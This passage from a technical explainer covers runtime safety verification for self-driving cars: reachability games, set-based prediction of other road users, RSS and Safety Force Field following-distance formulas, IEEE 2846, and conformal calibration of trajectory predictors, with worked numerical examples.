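If the starting area extends 4 units either side of the centre line and the obstacle extends 2, the object can always steer around the obstacle, but the tube reaches x = 6 and overlaps it, causing a false alarm. If the starting area instead extends 2 units and the obstacle 4, the object cannot get around the obstacle from some starting points, but the tube ends at x = 4 and shows no danger. Both errors occur because the tube's definition allows a different starting point for each control, while a real vehicle has only one starting point.

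A backward reach set can also miss a collision, because it records where the object is at one exact time, and by then the object may have passed through the obstacle. Mitchell finds that backward calculations are more likely than forward ones to become numerically unstable, which is a good reason to use forward sets where they are valid.

Forward reachable sets can mislead even when they describe each vehicle correctly. In Rufus Isaacs's game of two cars, a pursuer tries to catch an evader, and each has a minimum turning radius. The pursuer's reachable set can contain every place the evader can reach before the pursuer can force a capture. Chaudhari and Chakraborty (2020), in *A time-optimal feedback control for a particular case*, give an example in which the pursuer has a top speed of 2 and the evader 1.15, and they start 11 units apart, facing in opposite directions. The pursuer's set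 contains the evader's at time 31.34, but with optimal play on both sides, capture takes until 35.9.

The pursuer can reach each of the evader's possible positions in time, but it may have to turn left first for some and right first for others. It has to commit to a turn before it knows where the evader will go. Requiring either the left-turn set alone or the right-turn set alone to contain the evader's set would be too strict. In another of Chaudhari and Chakraborty's examples, the pursuer catches the evader although neither set contains the evader's.

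### What each question costs to compute

Standard Hamilton-Jacobi solvers divide the state space into a grid, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Until recently, engineers had to solve the game in advance. The solver in Weekly and Bayen's *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) runs on a workstation graphics card and solves a pursuit game with three state variables in 9 milliseconds. A game with four variables takes 16 milliseconds on a coarse grid of 31 points per variable. With 51 points per variable it takes 0.22 seconds, which would miss the 0.1-second deadline in the sample requirement. The number of cells still grows exponentially, and Weekly and Bayen recommend other methods for games with more than four variables.

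Four variables are too few for most traffic. Leung and colleagues use five to describe two cars: relative position in two directions, relative heading and the two speeds. A third car adds four more. With 31 points per variable, a grid over nine variables has about 26 trillion cells and takes up over 100 terabytes at four bytes per cell.

Wang and colleagues avoid this by solving the game offline for one pair of cars and looking up V while the ego vehicle is driving. But winning against each car separately does not guarantee winning against all of them at once. The ego vehicle may need to brake to avoid the car in front and accelerate to avoid the car behind, and it cannot do both. Wang and colleagues describe a case where a car is surrounded by others and cannot avoid a collision if they all act adversarially.

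A monitor that checks one plan can check road users one at a time, because a plan that avoids every motion of each road user also avoids all of them together. Its computation therefore grows only in proportion to the number of road users.

In *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the computation the two approaches need on racing cars subject to disturbances, such as unexpected sideways slip. Their method fixes a control sequence and bounds every position the disturbances could lead to, so it has the same form as a plan check. On a desktop computer, it checks 1,024 control sequences, each 0.6 seconds long, nearly 60 times a second.

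The Hamilton-Jacobi alternative took over 38 hours to prepare for a car with three state variables. For a car with six, it took over 115 hours even on a coarser grid, and the simulated car crashed before completing three laps. The simpler car did drive about 6% faster with the Hamilton-Jacobi game solution. The track had no other traffic, so the comparison covers disturbances to one car but not the harder problem of other drivers.

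The exponential growth comes from the grid rather than from the game. In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, Wetzlinger and Althoff (2025) compute backward reachable sets for linear systems with well over a hundred state variables, and the computation time grows only polynomially. A turning car is not a linear system, so their algorithms do not apply to it directly.

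### The objection that the car will react

Checking one fixed plan ignores that the ego vehicle will keep watching the road. Da (2022) points out in *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* that a car that makes a new ten-second plan ten times a second drives only about 1% of each plan. Rejecting a plan because of its last few seconds therefore seems excessive, since by then the car will know more and have a newer plan.

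Da gives the example of an ego vehicle about to overtake a slow car in the next lane. The slow car might change lanes, so within a few seconds its forward reachable set fills both lanes and the ego vehicle has to stay behind. A human driver knows that whichever lane the slow car takes, the other will be free.

Da's solution is to plan a strategy, which assigns a trajectory to each possible future. The strategy has to meet two conditions:

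- If two futures are identical up to time t − δ, the strategy puts the ego vehicle in the same place at time t in both, where δ is the sensing delay.
- Each trajectory avoids a collision in its own future.

At any moment, the ego vehicle follows the trajectory for some future that matches what it has seen so far. The delay condition ensures that, up to that moment, this trajectory agrees with the collision-free trajectory for the future that will actually happen. So the ego vehicle is safe without having a single trajectory that is safe in every future. This has the same form as the game (one strategy for all futures), except that the ego vehicle is the side that reacts late.

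Designers of plan monitors can reply that replanning already lets the car react, since each approval covers only a short stretch of driving and the stored fail-safe trajectory. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a planner that gradually moves a rejected motion towards the fail-safe trajectory until the motion passes the safety check.

The car can drive all of Plan B by replanning, even though the monitor would reject it as a single commitment. Suppose the monitor approves half a second of driving at a time, followed by braking at 6 m/s². Each approval needs 43.3 metres. If the front car holds its speed, the space available is 54.1 metres at the start, 51.6 after half a second and 49.1 after a second, so every check passes. If the front car brakes fully from the start, the space after half a second is 44.1 metres and the check still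 passes. After a second it is 34.1 metres, so the monitor rejects the next half-second. The car then carries out the stored braking, which takes 33.3 metres, and so ends up having driven Plan A.

The reply does not cover part of the overtaking example, where there may be a period in which no single fallback is safe against both of the slow car's choices, although each choice has a safe response. The monitor would then hold the ego vehicle back from an overtake that a good strategy could complete. This makes the monitor less permissive but not unsound.

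Planners can narrow the gap by branching, which means planning a shared first stretch and then a separate continuation for each thing the other driver might do. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review these methods in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*. They find that researchers increasingly use branching for uncertain interactions but mostly handle faults inside the car by switching to a fallback.

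A monitor could check such a plan branch by branch, using Da's two conditions, but it would also have to rely on the software that decides which branch applies. Zheng and colleagues give an example threshold of 95% confidence that the other driver has committed to a cut-in, and warn that any guarantee then depends on how reliable that judgement is.

Keeping one fixed fallback also helps if the car loses its sensors after making a plan. Da concedes that the car can then no longer react, and only a fixed trajectory that avoids every known reachable set will keep it safe.

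### Where games do help

Collision games suit a safety filter, which monitors the current state and intervenes as late as possible. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) explains that solving the game gives the largest set of states in which the ego vehicle can stay safe against the worst opponent. A filter that uses this whole set interferes as little as any sound filter can. Many such filters switch to the ego vehicle's best control when V gets close to zero. Wang and colleagues prefer a version that only rules out controls that would let V fall, because sudden takeovers can disrupt traffic or cause rear-end collisions.

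In the example, suppose the ego vehicle sets off on Plan B and the front car immediately brakes fully. While the ego vehicle holds 20 m/s, V falls by 20 metres a second and reaches zero after 1.45 seconds. A filter that waited until then would have to brake at 8 m/s² all the way to a stop. If the brakes delivered only 7 m/s², the ego vehicle would hit the front car at 7 m/s (25 km/h). A late filter therefore needs a margin in case the car's own brakes are weaker than assumed, and makes more sense as a final backup to a plan monitor than as a replacement for one.

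A monitor can also use the solution of a game to identify safe end states. This matters when a plan ends with the car still moving, as simulations by Gould and colleagues show. In 540 runs, their method cut crashes from 141 to 26. In 25 of those 26 crashes, the car had started too close to the edge of the track to find a safe control. Gould and colleagues suspect that the remaining car followed a sequence that was safe for its 0.6 seconds but led to a state from which it could not avoid crashing.

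Requiring every plan to end at a standstill avoids this, but a monitor that has the game's solution can also accept plans that end with the ego vehicle still moving. After the first second of Plan A, if the front car has been braking fully, the gap is 31 metres, the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and the front car at 7 m/s. V is then 9.1 metres, so the ego vehicle can still avoid a collision. The monitor has to check this for every state the front car could be in by then.

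Testers can use the game to make difficult cases with known answers. At 20 and 15 m/s, the boundary is a gap of 10.9 metres. If a test starts with a gap of 10 metres, no plan is safe, so a monitor that accepts any plan is wrong. At 12 metres, braking immediately at 8 m/s² is safe with about a metre to spare, so a monitor with the same braking limits that rejects this plan has raised a false alarm.

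Solving the game also gives the opponent's best control, which testers can replay in simulation. However, this control is the best reply to an ego vehicle that drives as well as possible, and a different move may be more dangerous to one following a poor plan. To find a failure in a particular plan, testers should hold it fixed and search the behaviour set for a motion that causes a collision.

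## Bounding other road users with physics and traffic rules

So far, the front car's behaviour set has been defined by one number, the 8 m/s² limit on its braking and acceleration. Real traffic also contains pedestrians, cyclists and cars that change lanes, and the limits engineers choose for them determine which plans pass. Engineers can use such limits to compute everywhere a road user could be, or to derive a formula for the distance to keep.

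### From a measurement to a region of road

Computing the places is called set-based prediction. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, describe a fuller version of the prediction in Pek and colleagues' safety layer. In every planning cycle, the software does the following for each road user:

1. It takes the measured position, speed and heading, each as a range wide enough to contain the measurement error.
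2. It applies a motion model. The simplest one treats the road user as a point that can accelerate in any direction, up to a limit a.
3. It computes the forward reachable set for each short interval of time.
4. It adds the road user's dimensions to get the occupancy.
5. It repeats the calculation with models of other limits, such as engine power and traffic rules, and keeps only the area that all the models allow.

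In the simplest model, a road user that starts at position x₀ with velocity v₀ satisfies, after time t:

|x(t) − (x₀ + v₀t)| ≤ ½at²

With an acceleration limit of 8 m/s², the road user can be 4 metres from its expected position after one second, 16 metres after two and 36 metres after three. Measurement error adds less. An uncertainty of half a metre in position and half a metre per second in speed adds 2 metres after three seconds.

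In the version of the two-car example where the front car starts 40 metres ahead at 15 m/s, its rear bumper would be at 85 metres after three seconds if it held its speed. The acceleration limit alone allows any position from 49 to 121 metres. A car braking as hard as that limit allows stops at 54.1 metres and could get closer only by reversing, so a ban on reversing removes the nearest 5 metres or so of the range.

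The limit on engine power shortens the occupancy more, at the far end. Koschi and Althoff assume that above 7 m/s a car's maximum acceleration is inversely proportional to its speed, so at 15 m/s it is 3.7 m/s². The front car can then cover at most 59 metres in three seconds instead of 81. With both limits, its occupancy shrinks from 77 metres of lane to 50. An ego vehicle following the car benefits only from the change at the near end, but the far end matters when a car approaches from behind or from the side.

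The calculation has to cover whole time intervals because a collision can happen between two checks. If two oncoming cars, each 5 metres long and travelling at 25 m/s, are on course to collide head-on, their predicted positions overlap for only 0.2 seconds. A monitor that checked every quarter of a second could miss the collision.

### Why the sets are too large on purpose

Computing the exact region would take too long, so Koschi and Althoff use polygons for position and separate ranges for speed. This approximation includes impossible combinations, such as a car that has accelerated all the way to the far end of its region but is nearly stationary there. These combinations can cause false alarms, but a polygon that left out part of the true region would make the monitor unsound.

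Over-approximation also makes it safe to combine models. If the real motion lies inside every model's region, it also lies inside their overlap. Engineers can therefore add traffic rules one at a time, and omitting a rule only leaves the overlap larger than necessary.

When a traffic rule removes an area from another car's predicted occupancy, that area should be underestimated rather than overestimated, because removing too much would hide possible collisions. Koschi and Althoff assume that a car merging in front of the ego vehicle leaves it a safe distance, so they subtract a strip of the ego vehicle's lane from the other car's occupancy, and they deliberately make this strip too small.

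Sets can prove a manoeuvre collision-free if the limits are right. A probability distribution would be less cautious but cannot provide this proof, as Althoff and Magdici point out in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*. In their group's earlier checks against recordings of 1,074 vehicles and 400 pedestrians, every recorded path stayed inside its predicted set. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because even if the 400 pedestrians were a random sample, up to about three in 400 pedestrians could still break the limits, at 95% confidence.

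### Layers of assumptions and how the software drops them

Pek and colleagues assume that road users have limited acceleration, do not reverse or enter oncoming lanes, and stop accelerating once they reach a set speed. Koschi and Althoff add more assumptions, many of them from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. For example, they assume that drivers give way to those with priority and exceed the speed limit by at most 20%.

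When a road user exceeds a numerical limit, the software raises that limit, for that road user alone, to the measured value plus a margin. For example, if a car brakes at 9 m/s², its limit becomes 9.5 m/s². If a car enters a lane meant for oncoming traffic, the software assumes it may use any lane, and if it leaves the road, the software stops confining its predicted motion to the road. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, the group's prediction tool, works the same way. Each loosened assumption enlarges the other road user's predicted occupancy and leaves the ego vehicle less room.

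In March 2019 Koschi and Althoff ran the prediction in a BMW on four 17-kilometre drives between Unterschleißheim and Munich. They counted how often the software had to loosen each assumption.

| Assumption | Starting limit | Share of predictions that loosened it |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle acceleration and braking | 8 m/s² | 0.03% |
| Vehicle speed | 1.2 times the speed limit | 0.21% |
| Vehicle stays in permitted lanes | – | 2.27% |
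| Cyclist acceleration and braking | 3.5 m/s² | 0.59% |
| Cyclist stays in permitted lanes | – | 31.07% |
| Pedestrian acceleration | 1 m/s² | 6.91% |
| Pedestrian speed | 2 m/s | 5.83% |

Koschi and Althoff attribute most of the violations to poor measurements and incomplete maps. That is plausible for vehicles, since the highest acceleration the software recorded was well over 14 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver. Missing lanes in the map probably explain much of the cyclists' 31%.

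The pedestrian limits, though, look too tight. Two metres per second is a brisk walk, and the engineering association IEEE (2022) lists measured top speeds of 4 m/s for joggers and 4.6 m/s for a jaywalker. The software can raise the limit only after it detects someone running. The Munich researchers have used pedestrian acceleration limits of 0.6, 1 and 2 m/s² in different tests. After two seconds, these allow a pedestrian to be up to 1.2, 2 or 4 metres from the expected position.

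A monitor can loosen an assumption too late, as with the front car that braked hard at 5 metres. Suppose an oncoming car crosses the centre line 60 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, with both travelling at 20 m/s. If neither brakes, they will meet in 1.5 seconds. The ego vehicle needs 2.5 seconds to stop, so braking can only make the crash less severe.

### What legal safety leaves out

Koschi and Althoff argue that absolute safety is impossible, since anyone can drive into the back of a car. Legal safety requires only that the ego vehicle never cause an accident, so such a crash would not violate it. They also argue that no collisions would occur if every road user were legally safe.

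The group's tests show that this approach places few demands on the planner. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, the vehicle executed only safe trajectories in recorded urban scenarios, even with a planner that ignored all other traffic. In November 2018, Koschi and Althoff ran a similar test with a real BMW in a car park. The planner kept planning to drive on at 2 m/s along a fixed path while a pedestrian stood in the way. The monitor could not verify a new trajectory, so the car executed its stored braking manoeuvre and stopped. It drove on after the pedestrian had left.

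However, legal safety does not cover accidents that the ego vehicle could have prevented but did not cause. Koschi and Althoff suggest a separate mode that reduces the severity of unavoidable collisions.

Traffic law also doesn't set all the numbers. The 8 m/s² limit is an assumption about tyres and roads, and braking harder doesn't violate any traffic rule. German regulations let developers assume that vehicles in front brake at up to 10 m/s², according to IEEE's 2022 overview. At 10 m/s², the front car in the example can stop 51.3 metres ahead instead of 54.1. Plan A (one second at 20 m/s, then braking at 6 m/s²) needs 53.3 metres, so the ego vehicle would hit the front car at 5 m/s (18 km/h) and would normally be to blame.

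### A formula for the following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) replaces the predicted region with formulas. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. Their paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into rules for a car, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly.

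Suppose two cars are travelling in one lane, the rear car at speed v and the front car at speed w. The front car suddenly brakes at B, the highest rate the model allows. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates during that time at its maximum rate, a. It then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate, b.

- While responding, the rear car covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ.
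- While braking, it covers (v + aρ)²/(2b).
- The front car covers w²/(2B) before it stops.

The rear car must stop behind the front car, so the smallest safe gap is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the formula sets d to zero. In the example, v is 20 m/s and w is 15 m/s. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² in the meantime, ego braking of at least 6 m/s² and front-car braking of at most 8 m/s²:

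d = 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 14.06 = 32.9 metres

The actual gap of 40 metres is therefore safe. Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most here:

| Assumption changed | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 32.9 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 35.8 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 47.0 m |
| Ego vehicle takes 1 s to respond | 47.3 m |
| Ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² or more | 23.8 m |

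Allowing for a harder-braking front car adds less than 3 metres to the required following distance, so there is little reason to assume gentler braking. An extra half second of delay in the ego vehicle's own software adds over 14 metres.

The formula compares only the cars' stopping positions, which works if the front car brakes at least as hard as the rear car. Otherwise, the cars can be closest while both are still moving. In one example, both cars start at 20 m/s. The front car brakes at 4 m/s², while the rear car holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a required gap of zero, but the rear car needs 1 metre. Koschi and Althoff use a second formula for this case.

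Under RSS, a car whose gap to the car in front becomes too small may keep driving for the response time, but must then brake at the minimum rate or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always follows this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car keeps to its braking limit and doesn't reverse. When there are several cars around, the ego vehicle calculates the acceleration limit for each one and obeys the lowest. This works because the rule never requires a car to speed up for one behind it.

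In the example, the rule rejects Plan B, which holds 20 m/s for 1.5 seconds. If the front car brakes fully from the start, the gap becomes too small after 0.35 seconds, so the ego vehicle must be braking by 0.85 seconds. Plan A waits a full second before braking, so it also breaks the rule, even though it is collision-free under the same 8 m/s² limit. The formula allows for half a second of acceleration, which Plan A does not contain. A monitor that has the plan can check the planned motion instead and avoid this false alarm.

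Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call their model "sound" if it agrees with how people interpret the law, which differs from the two meanings discussed earlier. Their proof covers a simplified lane, and others have since examined the rules with formal tools. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses separate models for cars driving in the same direction and cars driving towards each other. It assumes that a car must stop and change gear to move from one model to the other.

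### Safety procedures

NVIDIA's Safety Force Field starts from a fallback manoeuvre for each road user, which Nistér, Lee and colleagues (2019) call a safety procedure in *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field*. For a car, this means braking firmly to a stop while steering along the lane or continuing on the current curve. A road user's "claimed set" is all the space it could occupy at each moment if it braked at any rate between that of the safety procedure and the hardest possible.

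Before two claimed sets overlap, both road users must carry out their safety procedures or do something that helps at least as much to prevent the overlap. A car in front does not have to brake for one behind, because braking would make the overlap worse. A claimed set does not grow while the road user follows the procedure, so if everyone acts in time, the sets never overlap and nobody collides.

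If the safety procedure in the example is braking at 6 m/s² and the hardest braking is 8 m/s², the ego vehicle's front bumper would stop after 25 to 33.3 metres, and the front car's rear bumper would stop 54.1 to 58.8 metres ahead. The sets would meet only at a starting gap of 19.3 metres, compared with 32.9 metres under RSS. The difference comes entirely from the response time, which Nistér and colleagues leave to whoever builds the system. Adding RSS's half-second response time and possible acceleration gives 32.9 metres again.

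When two cars meet head-on, the approach relies on both of them braking. If the other car were coming towards the ego vehicle at 15 m/s in the same lane, both would have to start braking when they were 52.1 metres apart. If only the ego vehicle braked, it would take 3.3 seconds to stop, and the other car would cover 50 metres in that time, so they would crash. RSS also assumes that both cars brake.

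Nistér and colleagues put right of way in a separate layer so that basic collision avoidance doesn't depend on reading a traffic light or sign correctly. If a cyclist fails to yield, the car must brake even if it had priority. Koschi and Althoff, of the Munich group, instead use priority rules to rule out some motions of other road users, and stop relying on a rule once someone breaks it. This gives the ego vehicle more room, but it also means relying on the map and the software that reads the signals.

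### What IEEE 2846 leaves to the developer

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the numerical limits, but the main industry standard, IEEE 2846, gives the limits as symbols and leaves their values to the developer. For a list of common driving situations, it specifies which properties of other road users' motion a safety model must bound. When the ego vehicle follows another car, the model must assume a maximum braking rate for that car. When a pedestrian crosses, the model must assume limits on the pedestrian's speed, change of direction and response time.

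Under IEEE 2846, the chosen limits should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE defines as technically possible and occurring at a credible or measurable rate. This definition is open to argument, since braking at 9 m/s² surely happens at a measurable rate somewhere. The standard sets no pass mark for any situation, and IEEE's working group states that perception and prediction errors are outside its scope. A buyer can therefore learn from a claim to follow IEEE 2846 which quantities have limits, but not how strict those limits are.

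The base edition of IEEE 2846 dates from April 2022. IEEE's May 2026 status report (IEEE, 2026) lists an amendment, 2846a, that adds situations and types of road user. The approved draft was already on sale then, and formal publication was planned for the summer. A companion document, IEEE 3321, came out in April 2025 and explains how to find suitable values for a given performance target and how to update the assumptions as a situation develops. Aurora, NVIDIA, Waymo and Zoox are among the working group's eight voting members.

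### Do worst-case sets freeze the car?

The main objection to set-based prediction, which Pek and colleagues raise themselves, is that the sets grow until they block the whole road. If the acceleration limit is the only constraint, this happens almost at once. Two 2-metre-wide cars centred in adjacent 3.5-metre lanes are 1.5 metres apart. Accelerating sideways at 8 m/s², one could reach the other in 0.6 seconds, so the monitor would reject any plan to drive alongside another car.

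Pek and colleagues reply that the sets only need to cover a short time, because the monitor checks only the beginning of the plan and the fail-safe trajectory. This helps in town but less at high speed. From 20 m/s, half a second of driving and a full stop at 8 m/s² take 3 seconds. From 36 m/s (130 km/h) they take 5 seconds, and by then the acceleration limit allows 100 metres of deviation each way. Koschi and Althoff required the trajectory to end at a safe following distance when their test car was going too fast to stop within the 3-second horizon. This keeps the horizon short, but the ego vehicle still needs a safe continuation after the trajectory ends.

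Frequent updates free up some of the room, so the ego vehicle could drive all of Plan B by replanning while the front car held its speed. In the road tests, predicting two seconds ahead took about 10 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for many updates a second. Researchers are still working on faster methods, as in *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (2026).

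Neither reply deals with the car alongside, which could swerve within 0.6 seconds. For that case, the ego vehicle relies on other drivers obeying the rule against merging without leaving a safe distance. Koschi and Althoff find that assuming they do leaves enough free space on multi-lane roads. This assumption excludes drivers who change lanes without looking, so the monitor accepts more motion plans but covers less of what people actually do.

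Accounting for interactions between other road users can shrink the sets without assuming that anyone obeys the law. For example, a car cannot drive through a stationary car in front of it. Koschi and Althoff add such interactions to the prediction in *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*, but they left this step out of the 2019 road tests.

Those tests are the best evidence on whether the replies are enough. Over 29,818 planning steps, the software failed to find a new safe trajectory in only a few situations. In one, it had no information about who had priority, so its prediction had to allow for an oncoming car crossing the ego vehicle's lane. It also had no mapped lane for a cyclist riding alongside, so it had to allow for the cyclist moving in any direction.

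However, only the prediction ran live. The authorities had not yet approved automated driving on those roads, so Koschi and Althoff planned the trajectories afterwards from the recordings. They found that the car nearly always had an escape, wherever it was. A car that had to obey the monitor throughout might still have driven more slowly or missed gaps in traffic.

Althoff reports in *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, an announcement by the Technical University of Munich, that simulations showed no loss of driving performance. In tests by Chakraborty and colleagues, a monitor with worst-case sets rejected over 40% of safe plans. This result looks much worse, but it came from a harder test, which checked whether each given plan passed rather than whether any safe trajectory existed.

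### Traffic rules in logic and limits from data

Software can apply a traffic rule only if the rule is stated precisely. Rizaldi and Althoff's *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* translates some of the Vienna Convention's motorway rules into the language of a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

Cutting illegal areas out of a predicted region doesn't fully capture a traffic rule, because some of the remaining areas may be reachable only by breaking it. Where overtaking is forbidden, for example, removing the opposite lane still leaves the road in front of a slow vehicle, which the driver behind could reach only by overtaking. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) instead writes the rule in temporal logic, which can express what must hold over time, and computes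 a set that encloses all legal behaviour.

More recent work applies formalised rules to the ego vehicle's own decisions. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) presents a method that keeps the start of a trajectory that breaks a rule and searches for a legal continuation. It first computes the states the car could still reach without breaking the rule, for example by staying behind a stop line. If there are none, the search ends early.

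*SanDRA* (2025) uses a large language model to make driving decisions and checks each one by looking for motions that fit both the decision and the traffic rules while avoiding the areas it predicts other road users could occupy. These motions are guaranteed to be collision-free only if the other road users obey the rules it assumes, so those assumptions need to be chosen well even if the language model's decisions improve.

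Engineers can also take the limits from recordings of real driving. In *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022) used recordings of cars weaving through motorway traffic to learn limits that depend on the situation. They assumed that reasonable drivers never put themselves where they can no longer avoid a collision, and looked for the tightest limits that still contained the recorded actions. When they applied these limits to the other driver in a collision game, the resulting safety concept was less cautious than common ones.

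*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) classifies what a pedestrian is doing and then computes the reachable set only from recordings of people doing the same. This makes the set smaller, but if the classification is wrong, the set could leave out what the pedestrian does next.

The main difficulty with learning limits this way is accounting for rare behaviour. Leung, Veer and colleagues used only recordings of safe interactions, and the tightest limits around those recordings may exclude the emergency braking or sudden swerves that are most important for the monitor to allow for. Fixed limits such as 8 m/s² are cruder, but engineers can set them without crash data.

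## Bounding other road users with calibrated predictors

Many self-driving cars already run a trajectory predictor, a neural network that forecasts where other road users will go. It has learned from recordings that a car waiting at a red light usually stays there, which no acceleration limit can express. A monitor could use these forecasts to draw much smaller regions where other road users might go than worst-case assumptions require. But predictors are often wrong and tend to be overconfident. Chakraborty and colleagues developed FORCE-OPT, which turns a forecast into a region of road, enlarges that region by an amount measured on recorded driving, and rejects any plan that enters the enlarged region.

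### From a forecast to a region of road

Many predictors output a mixture of Gaussians for each road user at each future moment. A Gaussian is a bell-shaped distribution with a mean position and a covariance matrix, which describes its spread in each direction. Each Gaussian in the mixture, called a mode, has its own probability and often corresponds to a different manoeuvre.

The front car starts 40 metres ahead at 15 m/s. A predictor might give an 80% probability that it holds its speed, which puts its rear bumper near 85 metres after three seconds, and a 20% probability that it brakes at 3 m/s², which puts it near 71.5 metres.

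A Gaussian never quite falls to zero, so a region containing all the probability would cover the whole map. FORCE-OPT instead looks for a small region that contains a chosen share, τ. It draws an ellipse around each mode, with a size parameter c. The ellipse contains every point whose squared distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, is at most c. In two dimensions, such an ellipse holds a share 1 − exp(−c/2) of its mode's probability. The best sizes solve this problem:

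minimize Σ π√(λᵢ₁λᵢ₂) cᵢ

subject to Σ pᵢ(1 − exp(−cᵢ/2)) ≥ τ and every cᵢ ≥ 0

Here pᵢ is the probability of mode i, and λᵢ₁ and λᵢ₂ are the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix, the variances along the two axes of the ellipse. The first line is the total area of the ellipses. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is global, and a solver can find it in microseconds.

Suppose both modes in the example have the same spread and τ is 0.95. At the optimum, a little extra area must gain the same probability whichever ellipse it goes to, which means that p₁exp(−c₁/2) equals p₂exp(−c₂/2). These are the probabilities left outside the two ellipses. They add up to 0.05, so each is 0.025:

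c₁ = 2 ln(0.8/0.025) = 6.93

c₂ = 2 ln(0.2/0.025) = 4.16

If the standard deviation along the lane is 2 metres, the region extends 5.3 metres either side of the 85-metre mark and 4.1 metres either side of the 71.5-metre mark. Making both ellipses the same size would require c = 5.99 for each and increase the total area by 8%.

By the same arithmetic, the braking mode's best size would be zero if its probability were 2.5% or less. The region would then leave out hard braking, even though that is the manoeuvre that matters most for a car following behind.

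Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the smallest region containing all the probability equals the classical forward reachable set, apart from differences of zero area. This result requires the full, true distribution, whereas FORCE-OPT uses a learned distribution and cuts off its tails.

### Measuring how much to enlarge it

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for correcting a forecast's stated uncertainty using its past errors. It works with any predictor, however bad, although a bad one leads to large regions. In FORCE-OPT the steps are:

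1. Collect recorded scenes for calibration and run the predictor on each.
2. Solve the problem above to get the ellipses.
3. Look up where the road user actually went, and find the smallest factor by which the covariances must grow for the region to reach that point. This factor is the score.
4. Sort the scores and take the 95th percentile, η.
5. While driving, multiply every predicted covariance by η.

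The score is the smallest value of Vᵢ/cᵢ, where Vᵢ is the squared distance, in standard deviations, between the true position and the mean of mode i. Suppose the front car brakes at 5 m/s² and stops with its rear bumper at 62.5 metres. That is 9 metres, or 4.5 standard deviations, from the centre of the braking mode, so V is 20.25 and the score is 20.25/4.16 = 4.9. Multiplying the covariance by 4.9 makes the ellipse 2.2 times as long, so it just reaches the car. Scaling every covariance equally changes all the areas in the same proportion, so the best values of c stay the same and the software has to find them only once per forecast.

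This works because, if 99 calibration scores and one new score from the road all come from the same kind of driving, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest calibration score. The required condition, called exchangeability, is that shuffling the old and new examples does not change their joint probability.

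Guaranteeing a very low failure rate requires a lot of calibration data. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) sets the size of the prediction region from n error scores and an allowed failure rate δ, using the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. For a 5% failure rate, n must be at least 19, or the region is infinitely large. For one failure in 100,000, n must be at least 99,999, and with that minimum the region has to be large enough to cover the worst error in the data.

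Chakraborty and colleagues calibrated their predictor on 35,220 examples and found it overconfident. With five modes, the covariances had to grow by a factor of 1.9 at the first future time step and 31.7 at the sixth, which makes the ellipses at the sixth step 5.6 times as long and as wide. Before calibration, regions meant to hold 99% of the probability contained only 55% of the real futures in Singapore.

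### What 95% coverage promises

The guarantee is for coverage averaged over scenes. If coverage is 99% in the easiest 90% of scenes and 59% in the rest, the overall figure is still 95%. The difficult scenes may well be the ones where a driver cuts in or brakes suddenly. If emergency braking occurs in one future in 10,000, always excluding it from the region would hardly lower average coverage. In the example with η at 4.9, the region reaches back only to 62.5 metres, so it misses a car that brakes at 8 m/s² and stops at 54.1 metres.

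A guarantee of 95% in every scene would be better, but *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that finite data cannot provide this without further assumptions.

The exchangeability condition can fail in new cities, in new weather, or when the ego vehicle's actions change how others behave. Lindemann and colleagues assume the ego vehicle has no such effect, which they consider approximately true of a car that drives conservatively. The assumption is less plausible for a car merging into dense traffic, because the drivers around it have to respond.

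FORCE-OPT also treats road users separately. If ten cars each have an independent 95% chance of staying inside their regions, all ten do so only about 60% of the time. Lindemann and colleagues suggest covering all road users in a scene at once by using the largest error among them as the score, which makes the regions larger.

### Losing confidence in the predictor

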